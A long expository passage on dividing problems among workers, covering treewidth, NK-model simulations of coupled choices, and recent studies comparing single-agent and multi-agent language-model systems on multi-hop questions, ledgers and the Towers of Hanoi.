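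If the rooms are in a row, the graph is a chain. The first worker looks at rooms 1 and 2, which have four combinations of lighting. For each choice in room 2, the worker finds the cheapest choice in room 1 and reports the total cost, so the report has only two entries. The next worker uses it to find the cheapest choice in room 2 for each choice in room 3, and so on. The last worker picks the cheaper option for room 20, and the workers then go back through the tables to read off the other choices. This method, called dynamic programming, uses nineteen tables of four entries instead of searching through 1,048,576 combinations.

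It works because room 2 is a separator, a set of one or more decisions whose removal splits the graph into disconnected pieces. Once the workers have fixed the lighting in room 2, the choice in room 1 no longer affects the rooms beyond.

Treewidth measures how small the separators can be if we keep dividing a graph in this way. To find it, we put the decisions into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree. Every decision must be in at least one group, and any two decisions joined by a line must share a group. The groups that contain a given decision must also be connected in the tree, so that workers cannot drop a decision and later meet it again. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves. Marx writes in *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction*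 (2021) that treewidth faithfully models what the strategy "split on small separators and recurse" requires.

With n decisions, d options for each and treewidth w, dynamic programming takes a number of steps of the order of:

n × d^(w+1)

Marx credits this result to Eugene Freuder. If the twenty rooms form a four-by-five grid, the treewidth is 4. A worker then handles five rooms at a time and passes on the best cost for each of the 16 combinations for the last four rooms. If every room affects every other, the treewidth is 19, and a single worker must consider all twenty together.

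| Graph of the twenty rooms | Treewidth | n × d^(w+1) | Table entries actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 80 | 76 |
| Grid of 4 by 5 | 4 | 640 | 512 |
| Fully connected | 19 | About 21 million | About 1 million |

The last column is smaller because n − w tables are enough in these three graphs. For the fully connected graph, that is one table of 2^20 entries, no better than trying every combination.

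Width matters much more than the number of rooms. By the formula n × d^(w+1), a grid of 4 by 500 has 2,000 rooms and needs 64,000 steps, while a grid of 20 by 20 has only 400 rooms and needs about 839 million, although no room has more than four neighbours. A problem can therefore be hard to split even if each part affects only a few others, because many small ties may together leave no small separator.

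Disjointness explains why the tables cannot, in general, be much smaller. Suppose the rules only allow or forbid combinations, and Alice knows the rules on one side of a separator while Bob knows those on the other. A separator of s rooms can be lit in 2^s ways. Alice and Bob can each list the ways their own rules allow, and a complete plan exists only if the two lists share an entry. If the rules can produce any pair of lists, Alice and Bob have to exchange a number of bits proportional to 2^s, even if they accept some errors.

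A worker has time to read 3,600 words. At one word per entry, that is enough for a table covering eleven yes-or-no decisions (2,048 entries) but not twelve (4,096). Several workers could share a larger table, but each further decision in the separator doubles the table's size.

### Solving by cases

A hub variable can have lines to every other decision without making the treewidth large. Suppose the museum must choose between two lighting suppliers and then choose warm or cool lighting for each of nineteen rooms, and the rooms affect one another only through the supplier. This graph has a treewidth of 1. Once the supplier is fixed, nineteen workers can each choose the lighting for one room separately. They do this for both suppliers, assessing 2 × 19 × 2 = 76 options in all, and the worker at the top compares the two totals.

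Solving by cases leaves the choice of supplier until the results are in, whereas a design rule would fix it before the work began. It also avoids repeated guessing when the best value of the hub depends on the parts. If a novel has three possible narrators, the forty workers can each draft their chapter three times, once for each narrator. They write 120 drafts instead of 40, but no one has to start again because chapter 30 turned out not to suit the narrator. The worker at the top still needs some way to score the drafts in order to compare the three versions.

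Each additional hub multiplies the number of cases. Three hubs with ten options each give 1,000 cases, and the workers have to solve the rest of the problem in each one. If a hub is a quantity, such as total consumption in an economy, someone must first reduce it to a list of values. A longer list is less likely to miss the best value but takes more work.

Solving by cases can also break up a graph that has no natural hub. In the four-by-five grid of rooms, fixing the middle column leaves two separate blocks of eight rooms. The column has 16 possible settings, with two blocks to solve for each, so there are 32 jobs. Dynamic programming needs 48 table entries per job. The total of 1,536 is three times the 512 entries needed without cases, but all 32 jobs can run at the same time without exchanging information.

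### What the graph leaves out

The graph shows which decisions interact, but a high treewidth does not prove that a lot of information must cross between the parts. Suppose the museum's only rule is that an even number of the twenty rooms must have warm lighting. This rule connects every room to every other, so the treewidth is 19. But a worker who goes from room to room only has to pass on whether the number of warmly lit rooms so far is even or odd. Each room needs a table of four entries, one for each combination of even or odd and warm or not, so 80 entries are enough.

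A budget works in a similar way. If each option costs a whole number of euros and the limit is €100, the running total has 101 allowed values. With 20 rooms and two options per room, 20 × 101 × 2 = 4,040 entries are enough. Tracking this total turns the graph into a chain in which each room affects later ones only through the total. As in the Sussman anomaly, adding the right intermediate result can make a problem much easier to split.

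### When small separators are necessary

Small treewidth is enough for a fast solution, and Martin Grohe and Dániel Marx investigated whether it is also necessary. Their results concern graph families with larger and larger members, such as all chains or all square grids. A family has bounded treewidth if no member's treewidth exceeds some fixed number, which is true of chains but not of square grids.

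Marx's survey reports a theorem by Grohe, Schwentick and Segoufin that if a family of graphs has unbounded treewidth, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem whose graph belongs to it. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem requires that a computer can tell which graphs belong to the family, and it assumes an unproven conjecture called FPT ≠ W[1]. Roughly, the conjecture is that the time needed to find k people who all know one another in a large network grows as a power of the network's size, and that no fixed power is enough for every k.

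Grohe (2007) extended the result to constraints that each involve more than two decisions, up to a fixed number. He found that the relevant treewidth is that of the core, the smallest part onto which the pattern of constraints can be folded. If the museum's only rule is that neighbouring rooms must differ, the whole grid folds onto two neighbouring rooms, as a chessboard folds onto one black and one white square. Any solution for those two rooms can be repeated across the grid, however large the grid's treewidth.

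Marx proved a sharper bound in *Can You Beat Treewidth?* (2010). The usual method solves problems of size n and treewidth k in time proportional to n raised to a power that grows linearly with k. Marx showed that no algorithm can have an exponent that grows more slowly than k / log k, even for a special family of graphs with unbounded treewidth. His result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another unproven conjecture, which implies that the time needed to solve the hardest logical puzzles grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables.

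Both theorems allow arbitrary rules and, as *New Limits of Treewidth-based tractability in Optimization* (2018) points out, an unlimited number of options for each decision, so they do not directly settle what happens with yes-or-no decisions. In *Known Algorithms on Graphs of Bounded Treewidth are Probably Optimal*, Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh (2010) used a stronger assumption to study several problems with few options. One is to colour a graph so that connected dots have different colours, using q colours, where q is at least three. The usual method takes time proportional to q^w, apart from a polynomial factor. They showed that, under their assumption, no method can replace q with a smaller number for all graphs.

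The limits on communication are more secure because they do not depend on any unproven conjecture, but they too describe the worst case. A particular pair of diaries or museum plan may be much easier than the hardest one of the same size. If the rules have a helpful pattern, like the rule about an even number of warm rooms, a large treewidth may not make the problem hard.

All these results also require a precisely defined problem whose structure is known. *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* (Bonnet, 2024) shows that even then, finding the best separators can be hard. Someone who asks whether a city should build a tram line, for example, has no complete list of decisions from which to draw the graph, and no test that settles whether a combination of answers is right. The theorems therefore cannot establish whether such a question has a narrow interface.

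A planner could still sketch a graph from experience, but it would show only the ties the planner had thought of. Adding one missing tie raises the graph's treewidth by at most one, so the workers can usually cope with one extra tie if they know about it.

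## What goes wrong when coupled choices are made separately

Suppose one worker writes the first half of a manual and another writes the second. Each has to choose between inches (0) and millimetres (1). The manual is worth most if both halves use millimetres, less if both use inches, and least if they differ.

| | Second half in inches | Second half in millimetres |
|---|---|---|
| First half in inches | 5 | 2 |
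| First half in millimetres | 2 | 8 |

If both drafts start in inches, neither worker can improve the manual alone. A worker who switches to millimetres lowers the manual's score from 5 to 2, so both keep inches and the score stays at 5. Neither sees an error, because each has checked their own part and made the best choice available. As with parity, one bit passed between the workers would be enough to fix this, but neither has a reason to send it.

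If the drafts start with different units, the result depends on who acts first. The worker using inches would switch to millimetres and bring the score to 8, while the other would switch to inches and bring it to 5. If they act at the same time, both switch, the halves still differ, and the same thing happens in the next round. Workers who make coupled choices separately can therefore get stuck on a poor answer or keep undoing each other's work without settling on one.

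### Many choices and many peaks

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model extends the example to any number of choices. He developed it to study the evolution of organisms whose genes interact, and economists later applied it to firms and technologies. A problem in the model has N choices, each set to 0 or 1. Each choice contributes an amount that depends on its own setting and the settings of K others. This amount is a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random for each combination of those K + 1 settings. The score of a complete answer is the average of its N contributions.

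A peak is an answer that no single change can improve. The manual has two, at 5 and 8. When K = 0, the choices don't interact, so workers can set each one separately and there is only one peak. When K = N − 1, changing any choice changes every contribution, so answers that differ in a single choice have unrelated scores. Each answer has N such neighbours, and it is a peak if it scores higher than all of them. Any of these N + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N answers, so the average number of peaks is:

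2^N / (N + 1)

For ten choices this is 1,024/11, or about 93 peaks, and for twenty it is nearly 50,000. Only one peak is the best answer, and a solver who changes one choice at a time stops at the first peak they reach.

Frenken, Marengo and Valente (1999), in *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation*, give an example with three choices and K = 2.

| Answer | Score | Answer | Score |
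|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.47 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 001 | 0.50 | 101 | 0.40 |
| 010 | 0.70 | 110 | 0.63 |
| 011 | 0.53 | 111 | 0.43 |

The peaks are 100 and 010, and 100 is higher. Suppose three workers each control one choice and take turns, changing it only if that raises the score of the whole answer. They can end at 100 from only five of the eight starting points, but at 010 from seven.

In *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, Marengo and Dosi (2005) rank the eight answers in the same order and find a split that always works. One worker controls the first two choices and another controls the third. From 001, the first worker moves to 011, the second moves to 010, and the first then moves to 100. So workers can sometimes divide a problem safely even if every choice affects every other. But the first worker has to act again after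 seeing what the second has done, because with one turn each they would have stopped at 010.

Safe splits like this are uncommon in random problems. Marengo and Dosi found that with twelve choices, even when K was very small, one worker usually had to control all or nearly all of them to guarantee reaching the best answer. They also proved that some problems have no safe split. If the second-best answer differs from the best in every choice, as it does in the manual, only someone who controls every choice can move from the second-best to the best.

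### Splits that are too fine

To see how much a wrong split matters, Frenken and colleagues simulated a problem with twelve choices in three groups of four, where choices interacted only within their group. Solvers divided the problem into equal blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 choices, with thirty solvers for each block size. At every step, a solver picked a block at random, randomly changed some or all of its choices, and kept the result only if the score of the whole answer rose.

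| Choices per block | Result |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | Fast improvement at first, then most solvers stuck below the best answer |
| 4 | All solvers at the best answer |
| 6 | Slower improvement, with some solvers stuck |
| 12 | Slow, steady improvement that can bring all solvers to the best answer |

The blocks of six were larger than the true groups but still failed, because the boundary between choices 6 and 7 split the group of choices 5 to 8 in half. Larger blocks are not safer if they cut through a group.

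As with subgoals, smaller pieces leave fewer combinations to try. Three separate blocks of four binary choices have 48 combinations in total, while a single block of twelve has 4,096.

Frenken and colleagues then made the solvers compete. After every ten steps, they removed the thirty lowest-scoring solvers and replaced them with new ones that split the problem in the same ways as successful solvers. When the problem had true groups of two, three, four or six choices, solvers with matching blocks took over. When all twelve choices formed one group, only undivided search was sure to find the best answer, but solvers with smaller blocks were faster and displaced the solvers that used it.

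The result was similar for a nearly decomposable problem, in which a single link joined each group of four to the next. Blocks of four no longer guaranteed the best answer, but they still beat undivided search. Even blocks of three, which cut across the groups, remained fairly common.

Marengo and Dosi compared two solvers on a problem of twelve choices that could not be safely split into parts. The solver that changed one choice at a time led for the first 180 steps but soon got stuck. The solver that searched all twelve choices together overtook it and found the best answer after more than 3,000 steps. Anyone comparing the two during the first 180 steps would have picked the one with the worse final result.

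### Workers who see only their own part

The solvers in these simulations reject any change that lowers the score of the whole answer. Workers in factored cognition usually can't do that, because they see only their own part. Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal simulated this harder case in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*. Their main problem had thirty choices in five true modules of six choices each, with strong interactions inside each module and a few between modules. The simulated designers did not know this structure and divided the choices into between one and thirty modules of equal size.

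In each period, every module's team picked one of its choices at random and changed it if that would raise the module's own score. All the teams acted at once. Scores started at about 0.5. Ethiraj and Levinthal averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Modules in the design | Score after 100 periods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 |
| 3 | No significant difference from 5 modules |
| 5 (the true number) | 0.680 |
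| 6 | No significant difference from 5 modules |
| 10 or 15 | Significantly lower than with 5 modules |
| 30 | Moving between 0.565 and 0.575 |

The single team was slow because it tried only one change per period, while five teams tried five. It kept improving, and after 1,000 periods it scored 0.685, slightly higher than the five teams' final score. With thirty modules, the score rose and fell with little improvement after the tenth period, much as the manual's two writers keep switching units.

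When a true module is split between two teams, each team weighs a choice against only two of the module's other choices instead of all five. It makes changes that help its own half and harm the other half, while the other team is also making changes. Ethiraj and Levinthal note that a little of this disturbance can help by moving the whole design off a poor local peak.

In a second experiment, ten firms worked on the same problem and could also copy one another's modules if these scored higher than their own. The five-module design now reached 0.718, while designs with 15 or 30 modules still improved only a little. On average, each module below the true number lowered the score by 0.0059, and each module above it lowered the score by 0.0075, only about a quarter more. But when the true number is five, a designer can have at most four modules too few and as many as 25 too many.

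Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who don't know the true structure should prefer too few modules to too many. The one exception they found was when firms only copied modules and never tried changes of their own. Too many modules then did less harm than too few, because copying a large module replaces good choices along with bad ones. Their advice also assumes that one team can handle a large module. A worker with fifteen minutes may have to accept too fine a split because the true module is too big to read in that time.

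The paper's real example is Intel's Itanium processor, on which up to 500 engineers and other specialists worked in separate groups. When the project's leaders first fitted the modules together in 1996, the chip was too large to manufacture economically. Later, engineers made small design changes to speed up slow signals. Many of these changes upset the timing elsewhere on the chip, so engineers working on other modules had to redo their designs. One project can't show how often this happens, but the engineers' difficulties closely resemble those of the simulated teams.

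### When a wrong split is good enough

Whether a poor split matters depends partly on how good the answer has to be. Suppose a project contains ten separate pairs of choices like the one in the manual. The workers start from random settings and take turns in random order, so each pair is equally likely to end at 5 or 8. The project scores 65 out of 80 on average, which may be enough for a set of manuals. But all ten pairs end at 8 in only one of 1,024 attempts on average. If the pairs were steps in a proof, and a score of 5 meant the step was invalid, the split would almost always produce an invalid proof.

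Someone who can score finished answers can have the workers start again from different settings and keep the best result. With one pair, the chance that five attempts all miss the 8 is 1 in 32. With ten pairs, getting every pair right takes 1,024 attempts on average, unless each pair can be checked separately, as each dial of the clicking safe can.

Frenken and colleagues count an answer as good enough if its score is within some fraction ε of the highest possible. In their random problems, the blocks needed to be sure of a good enough answer shrank sharply as ε increased, so a solver who accepts a slightly worse answer can save a great deal of search. In the manual, however, the second-best peak is 37.5 per cent below the best, so a solver who accepts a loss of 20 per cent still has to make both choices together.

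Small blocks are not always faster. Marengo and Dosi also simulated problems whose choices were fully independent but whose scores changed at intervals. As the changes became more frequent, solvers with larger blocks took over, followed eventually by solvers that did not divide the problem at all. A change in the scores could turn a good answer into a very bad one. From there, a solver that could alter many choices at once was more likely to find an improvement, and its improvements were larger on average.

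### Whether random problems are a fair test

A critic can object that problems with random scores are a poor guide to real ones. In the NK model with K = N − 1, the score of one answer gives no information about the score of any other. Real problems have patterns that solvers can learn. An experienced writer, for example, knows without searching that both halves of a manual should use the same units. The average of 93 peaks for ten choices depends on there being no such patterns.

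Ethiraj and Levinthal reply that their model differs from Kauffman's on this point. They gave the problem a fixed modular structure, so similar answers tend to have similar scores. Their results also held with scores drawn from other probability distributions and with 48 or 60 choices. This answers part of the objection, but the scores inside each module were still random, and the teams could neither learn from experience nor redraw the boundaries between modules. Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that how designers choose the number of modules remains to be studied.

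Another reply is that the number of peaks depends on the solver as well as the problem. Frenken and colleagues point out that a solver who can change two choices at once may escape an answer that traps a solver who changes only one at a time. In their three-choice example, changing two choices at once lets a solver go straight from 010 to 100. So a solver who has learned which choices belong together faces fewer peaks.

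Marengo and Dosi argue, though, that finding the best split is harder than solving the problem, and their method for finding it starts from a complete ranking of all the answers. Their argument is strongest for a problem unlike any the solver has seen. Someone who faces many similar problems can find a split once and reuse it, as Korf's program did with its macros for Rubik's Cube. A solver can also get stuck when the scores are not random, as in the manual example.

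### People who keep a learned split

A split that worked on earlier problems may not suit the next one. In *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, Egidi and Narduzzo tested whether people then abandon it. They used Target the Two, a card game devised by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan, in which two partners try to place the red 2 on a space called the Target.

The game uses the 2, 3 and 4 of a red suit and a black suit. Each partner holds one card, and the other four are on the board, two of them face down. The partners take turns swapping their card for one on the board and may not talk. One partner can swap with the Target only if the two cards have the same colour, and the other only if they have the same number. Every move reduces their pay.

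If the black 4 is on the Target, neither partner can put the red 2 there directly. They can get there in two ways:

- The colour player puts the black 2 on the Target, and the number player replaces it with the red 2.
- The number player puts the red 4 on the Target, and the colour player replaces it with the red 2.

Each route gives the partners separate subgoals, so each partner can look for their own card. Of the 120 possible deals that need two steps, the first route is shorter in 54, the second is shorter in 54, and the routes are equally long in 12.

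Egidi and Narduzzo trained one group of pairs on deals that favoured the first route and another group on deals that favoured the second. Both groups then played the same 27 random deals. Each group mostly kept using the route it had learned, and the difference between the groups was significant (p < 0.0001). Of the 58 pairs they classified, 27 used one route almost throughout, even when the other was shorter. Only 11 used both routes in a coordinated way. In another eight, one partner sometimes tried the other route while their partner kept to the one they had learned first. Far fewer pairs kept to a single route in an earlier experiment without this training, which suggests that the training caused the habit.

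But keeping to one route did the players little harm. Pairs that used both routes in a coordinated way averaged 6.2 moves per deal, compared with 6.0 or 6.1 for pairs that used only one. Partners who switch routes can misread each other's moves, since a swap may fit either plan. A fixed route removes this doubt, which makes up for the deals where it is longer.

A later experiment in *Target-the-Two* (Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni, 2023) suggests that this advantage depends on experience. Several players, both expert and inexpert, again kept to a familiar route when it was not the best one. Routine helped only the inexpert players. Experts who looked for the best route in each deal were slower than those who followed a routine, but they needed fewer moves. Workers in factored cognition who see each problem only briefly have little chance to gain such experience.

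## When splitting a task helps language models

Each call to a language model depends only on the text in that call, so an experimenter can control exactly what information each call uses. Early studies split tasks mostly because models could not handle them whole. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-3 summarise novels by summarising short sections and then summarising the summaries, because a novel was too long for the model to read at once. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model answer the parts of a question in separate calls. Its written reasoning then reflected more accurately how it reached its answers, but it got somewhat fewer answers right than when it did all its reasoning in one call.

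Newer models can read a whole novel in one call. The studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore mostly examine when it is better to divide a task that one agent could attempt alone. An agent is a language model that works through a task over one or more calls. Its context normally grows as it works, because it retains everything the agent has read and written.

### Why one agent should do at least as well

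Suppose one agent has the full context of a task and another has only a summary of it. The first agent could write the same summary, ignore everything else and answer exactly as the second would, so its lowest possible error rate cannot be higher. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If Y is the right answer, C the full context and M a message written from C, then:

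I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the mutual information between Y and C, which measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y.

An early version of *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extended the argument to networks of agents. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes the theorem as showing that a single decision-maker with all of the network's information does at least as well as the network, unless some agent brings in new information from outside. An agent that runs a test or looks something up can therefore add information that no summary could.

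Both proofs are about ideal reasoners that use everything in their context, however long. Tran and Kiela also tested real models on multi-hop questions, which require finding several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a particular film was born. They set the same limit on total thinking tokens (the word fragments a model writes while reasoning) for a single agent as for several agents combined.

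In one design, a planner split the question into ordered steps, a series of agents worked through them, and a final agent combined the results. In another, the planner looked for roughly independent subtasks. The table gives the average accuracy across four models and two question sets.

| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Steps in sequence | Subtasks in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% |
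| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% |

The single agent lost only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in any of the designs. Three other designs gave several agents the whole question instead of dividing it. With 10,000 tokens, these designs scored between 42.0 and 42.3 per cent, almost the same as the single agent, so the designs that divided the question did worst at that budget.

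Tran and Kiela looked more closely at Gemini 2.5 Flash with a cap of 1,000 tokens. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequence of agents was right on 72. When only the single agent was right, the agents in the sequence had considered nearly twice as many people, places and other entities as it had, and had drifted from the question. In 23 of these cases, they wrote down the right answer while reasoning but left it out of the final response.

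When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led, but at 70 per cent the sequence was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic hurt both systems without changing which was ahead. Random tokens are an artificial kind of damage, but the reversal shows that the single agent's advantage depends on its ability to use what is in its context.

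### Several answers to each step

Tang and colleagues (2025) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They prove that the advantage of a team over a single agent grows without limit as a task gets longer. Anchan and Sen explain how the model works. N agents answer every step independently, and a selector picks the right answer with probability r if any of them has found it. If one agent gets a step right with probability σ, the team does so with probability:

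r × (1 − (1 − σ)^N)

If one agent gets each step right with probability σ = 0.9, three independent agents with a perfect selector get each step right with probability 0.999. Over 50 steps, a single agent succeeds about 0.5 per cent of the time and the team about 95 per cent.

But in this model no agent passes anything to another, and the team makes three calls for every one the single agent makes. The team's advantage comes from repeating each step, not from dividing the task. The advantage also shrinks if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when they are copies of the same language model.

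Many experiments mix up these effects by comparing a team with a single attempt by one agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies for this problem. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where the team beat a single attempt, it had no advantage over one model that answered several times and combined its answers, for example by majority vote. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines with repeated answers or a matched budget. The audit covers many kinds of team, including some that never divide a task, so this average does not measure the effect of splitting.

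Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages between agents cannot add information about the answer if every agent already has the same evidence. The messages may still help a model use that evidence better, but giving the model more time to think may also do this. A team has a clearer advantage when it lets each agent work with a shorter context.

### The crossover

Anchan and Sen propose a model in which an agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up. Handing the work to a fresh agent shortens the context but loses whatever the previous agent's summary left out.

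A task in the model has L steps, and each step adds k tokens to the context. Instead of the probability of failure, Anchan and Sen use the log-loss, which is −ln(1 − probability of failure), because log-losses add up over the steps where the probabilities of success multiply. A log-loss of 0.02 means a success rate of about 98 per cent. In the simplest version, the log-loss of a step rises in a straight line with c, the number of tokens in the context:

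g(c) = g₀ + λc

Each handoff adds a log-loss, h, for the information the summary leaves out. The benefit of starting with a shorter context enters separately, through g.

Their running example is an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction per step. The figures are illustrative. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The log-loss of a step is 0.002 + 0.000005c, and h is 0.02. The single agent's failure rate then rises from about 1 per cent on the first transaction to 5 per cent on the 22nd and 19 per cent on the 100th.

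Now suppose a fresh agent takes over after every transaction. It reads 1,700 tokens, which gives a log-loss of 0.0105, and the handoff adds 0.02, for a total of 0.0305. The single agent's log-loss at step t is 0.007 + 0.002t, which passes 0.0305 at step 12. Beyond that point each step costs the single agent more than a handoff would, but it did better on the earlier steps. Its total log-loss becomes the larger of the two only when the ledger has 22 transactions. In general, with summaries of s tokens, handing over after every step pays when:

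L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

For the ledger, the right-hand side is 0.043 / 0.002, or 21.5.

### The best size for a piece

Agents do not have to hand over after every step. Suppose each does m steps. On its i-th step, an agent carries i × k tokens of its own transactions, which add λki to the log-loss. The average over m steps is λk(m + 1)/2. One handoff every m steps adds h/m per step. In a long task, nothing else depends noticeably on m, so the best m makes this sum as small as possible:

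λkm/2 + h/m

The first term grows with m and the second shrinks. The sum is smallest where its derivative, λk/2 − h/m², is zero, which gives:

m = √(2h / (λk))

For the ledger, this is √(0.04 / 0.002), or about 4.5 transactions per agent. Because of the square root, handoffs that lose four times as much only double the best size. The same illustrative figures give these results for a ledger of 100 transactions:

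| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 49 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 19 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

Splitting also starts to help on shorter ledgers when each agent handles more transactions. If each agent does four, splitting already helps with a ledger of eight, so the crossover at 22 applies only to agents that hand over after every transaction.

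If a longer context causes no extra mistakes, λ is zero, so handoffs only hurt performance and the single agent wins at any length, as in Tran and Kiela's proof. If the log-loss rises at first and then levels off, handing over after every step may never help, although handing over larger pieces does, because one handoff then spares an agent the extra mistakes of a long context on several steps. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, agents that each do one step never beat the single agent, but agents that each do two steps first beat it when the task is 26 steps long.

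The model assumes that steps fail independently, that one failure ruins the task and that every handoff loses the same amount. Anchan and Sen note that the last assumption may fail for larger pieces, because each summary then has to support more of the later work. The model also suits some tasks much better than others. A ledger's balance sums up most of what came before, as a room's average temperature does in Simon's building. For a novel, which has no such number, h could be very large.

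### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen tested their model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Each ledger began with a balance of 50,000, which the agent had to update after every transaction. Some transactions required only the current balance, but others, such as reversing an earlier deposit, required an amount from three to twelve steps back, which the new entry identified only by an ID.

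They measured the effect of long contexts separately from the loss at handoffs. In the single-agent runs, the share of steps that failed rose from 2.7 per cent with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71 per cent with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff loss, they had an agent process twelve transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once with a new agent that had only a note.

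The fresh agents, with notes averaging 183 tokens, failed on 2.0 per cent of steps, compared with 5.2 per cent for agents that kept the whole conversation. A handoff loss appears only after correcting for the difference in context length. It is then 0.036 for five transactions, which lowers the chance of getting all five right by about 3.5 per cent. These figures exclude percentage fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too.

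Given these measurements, the model predicts that agents handling five transactions each will start to outperform a single agent at 10 transactions. Anchan and Sen ran both systems on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with 100 ledgers of each length. A run counted as a success if every balance change other than fees was correct and every note carried the balance forward.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | Split, predicted | One agent, observed | Split, observed |
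|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 61% | 50% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 27% | 6% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 11% |

The split system did better at all three lengths, and its success rates were within 9 percentage points of the predictions. It also got the final balance exactly right more often, in 64 ledgers against 49 at the shortest length and in 10 against none at the longest. But it failed on about nine in ten ledgers with 100 transactions.

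No run was short enough to show the single agent doing better, so the experiment did not test the crossover. The estimate of 10 transactions is rough, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. The range for the handoff loss runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data do not establish that the handoffs lost anything. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis only after finishing all the runs. They tried one model, one task and one piece size, which leaves the square-root rule untested. The split system wrote about twice as much text as the single agent at 20 transactions, mostly in its notes, but the totals were almost equal at 100.

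The notes suited this task unusually well. Each was supposed to contain the balance, every amount still on hold, and the IDs and sizes of the last twelve transactions. No entry referred back more than twelve steps, so a complete note held everything a later agent could need. Anchan and Sen could specify such a note because they had designed the ledgers and knew how the transactions interacted.

How quickly an agent gets worse also depends on what counts as a failure. In a pilot study, the same model solved arithmetic problems after reading varying amounts of irrelevant text. It got between 3.5 and 6 per cent of the answers wrong at every length, up to about 63,000 tokens. But the share of responses missing the required final line rose from zero to 25.5 per cent at the greatest length, where 47 of the 51 responses missing that line still gave the right number. If the model was losing track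 of an instruction at the start of the text, repeating the instruction beside the question might solve the problem without splitting the task.

### What a handoff should contain

A handoff can lose less information without a longer note. The later version of Ao and colleagues' paper studies a coordinator who receives short reports from specialists and can go back to the original records. Two reports of the same length and accuracy can leave the coordinator with very different amounts of work.

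Suppose two service providers must visit a customer at the same time. Each is free in only one of 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99. One specialist knows the first provider's slot, another knows the second's, and each may report one digit to a coordinator. If both report the first digit and the digits match, ten slots are still possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks to find out whether the providers are free together. If one specialist reports the first digit and the other reports the second, only one slot could suit both providers, and two checks are enough.

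The report most likely to settle a question immediately can leave the most work when it fails. Suppose a service centre needs one outside provider and has 100 records. Each record has a 10 per cent chance of containing one provider, who could be any of 100 people. A specialist reads each record and answers one yes-or-no question for a coordinator. Asking "is this particular person available?" gives the coordinator the best chance of finishing without reading any records, but that chance is only about 10 per cent. By Ao and colleagues' formula, the coordinator has to read about nine records on average and may have to read all 100. Asking "is anyone available?" leaves at most one record to read.

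The answer to the second question works like one of Ought's pointers, because it shows the coordinator where to look without repeating what is there. In a long task, a note could similarly list what each earlier step dealt with, and a later agent could reopen the steps it needs. Ao and colleagues assume that all reports are accurate and that the designer knows what kind of decision the coordinator will face. Both assumptions may fail when a language model writes the summary.

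### A million moves without an error

When handoffs lose nothing, the square-root formula favours the smallest possible pieces. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which handoffs lose almost nothing. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments, models that tried to write out the whole solution mostly failed with more than five or six disks (six disks take 63 moves).

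Meyerson and colleagues had each call to gpt-4.1-mini choose a single move. The model received a strategy for solving the puzzle, the position of every disk and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, and a program passed both to the next call. Each of the 20 disks is on one of three pegs, so 32 bits are enough to record the position. Besides the position, the next call needs only the last move from the history, however long that history is.

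To prevent errors, the program repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and every mistake produces the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of v votes to win, the right one wins with probability:

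p^v / (p^v + (1 − p)^v)

For a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong, this gives:

| Lead required | Expected wrong moves in the whole puzzle | Chance of no wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1,050 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 0.001 | 99.9% |

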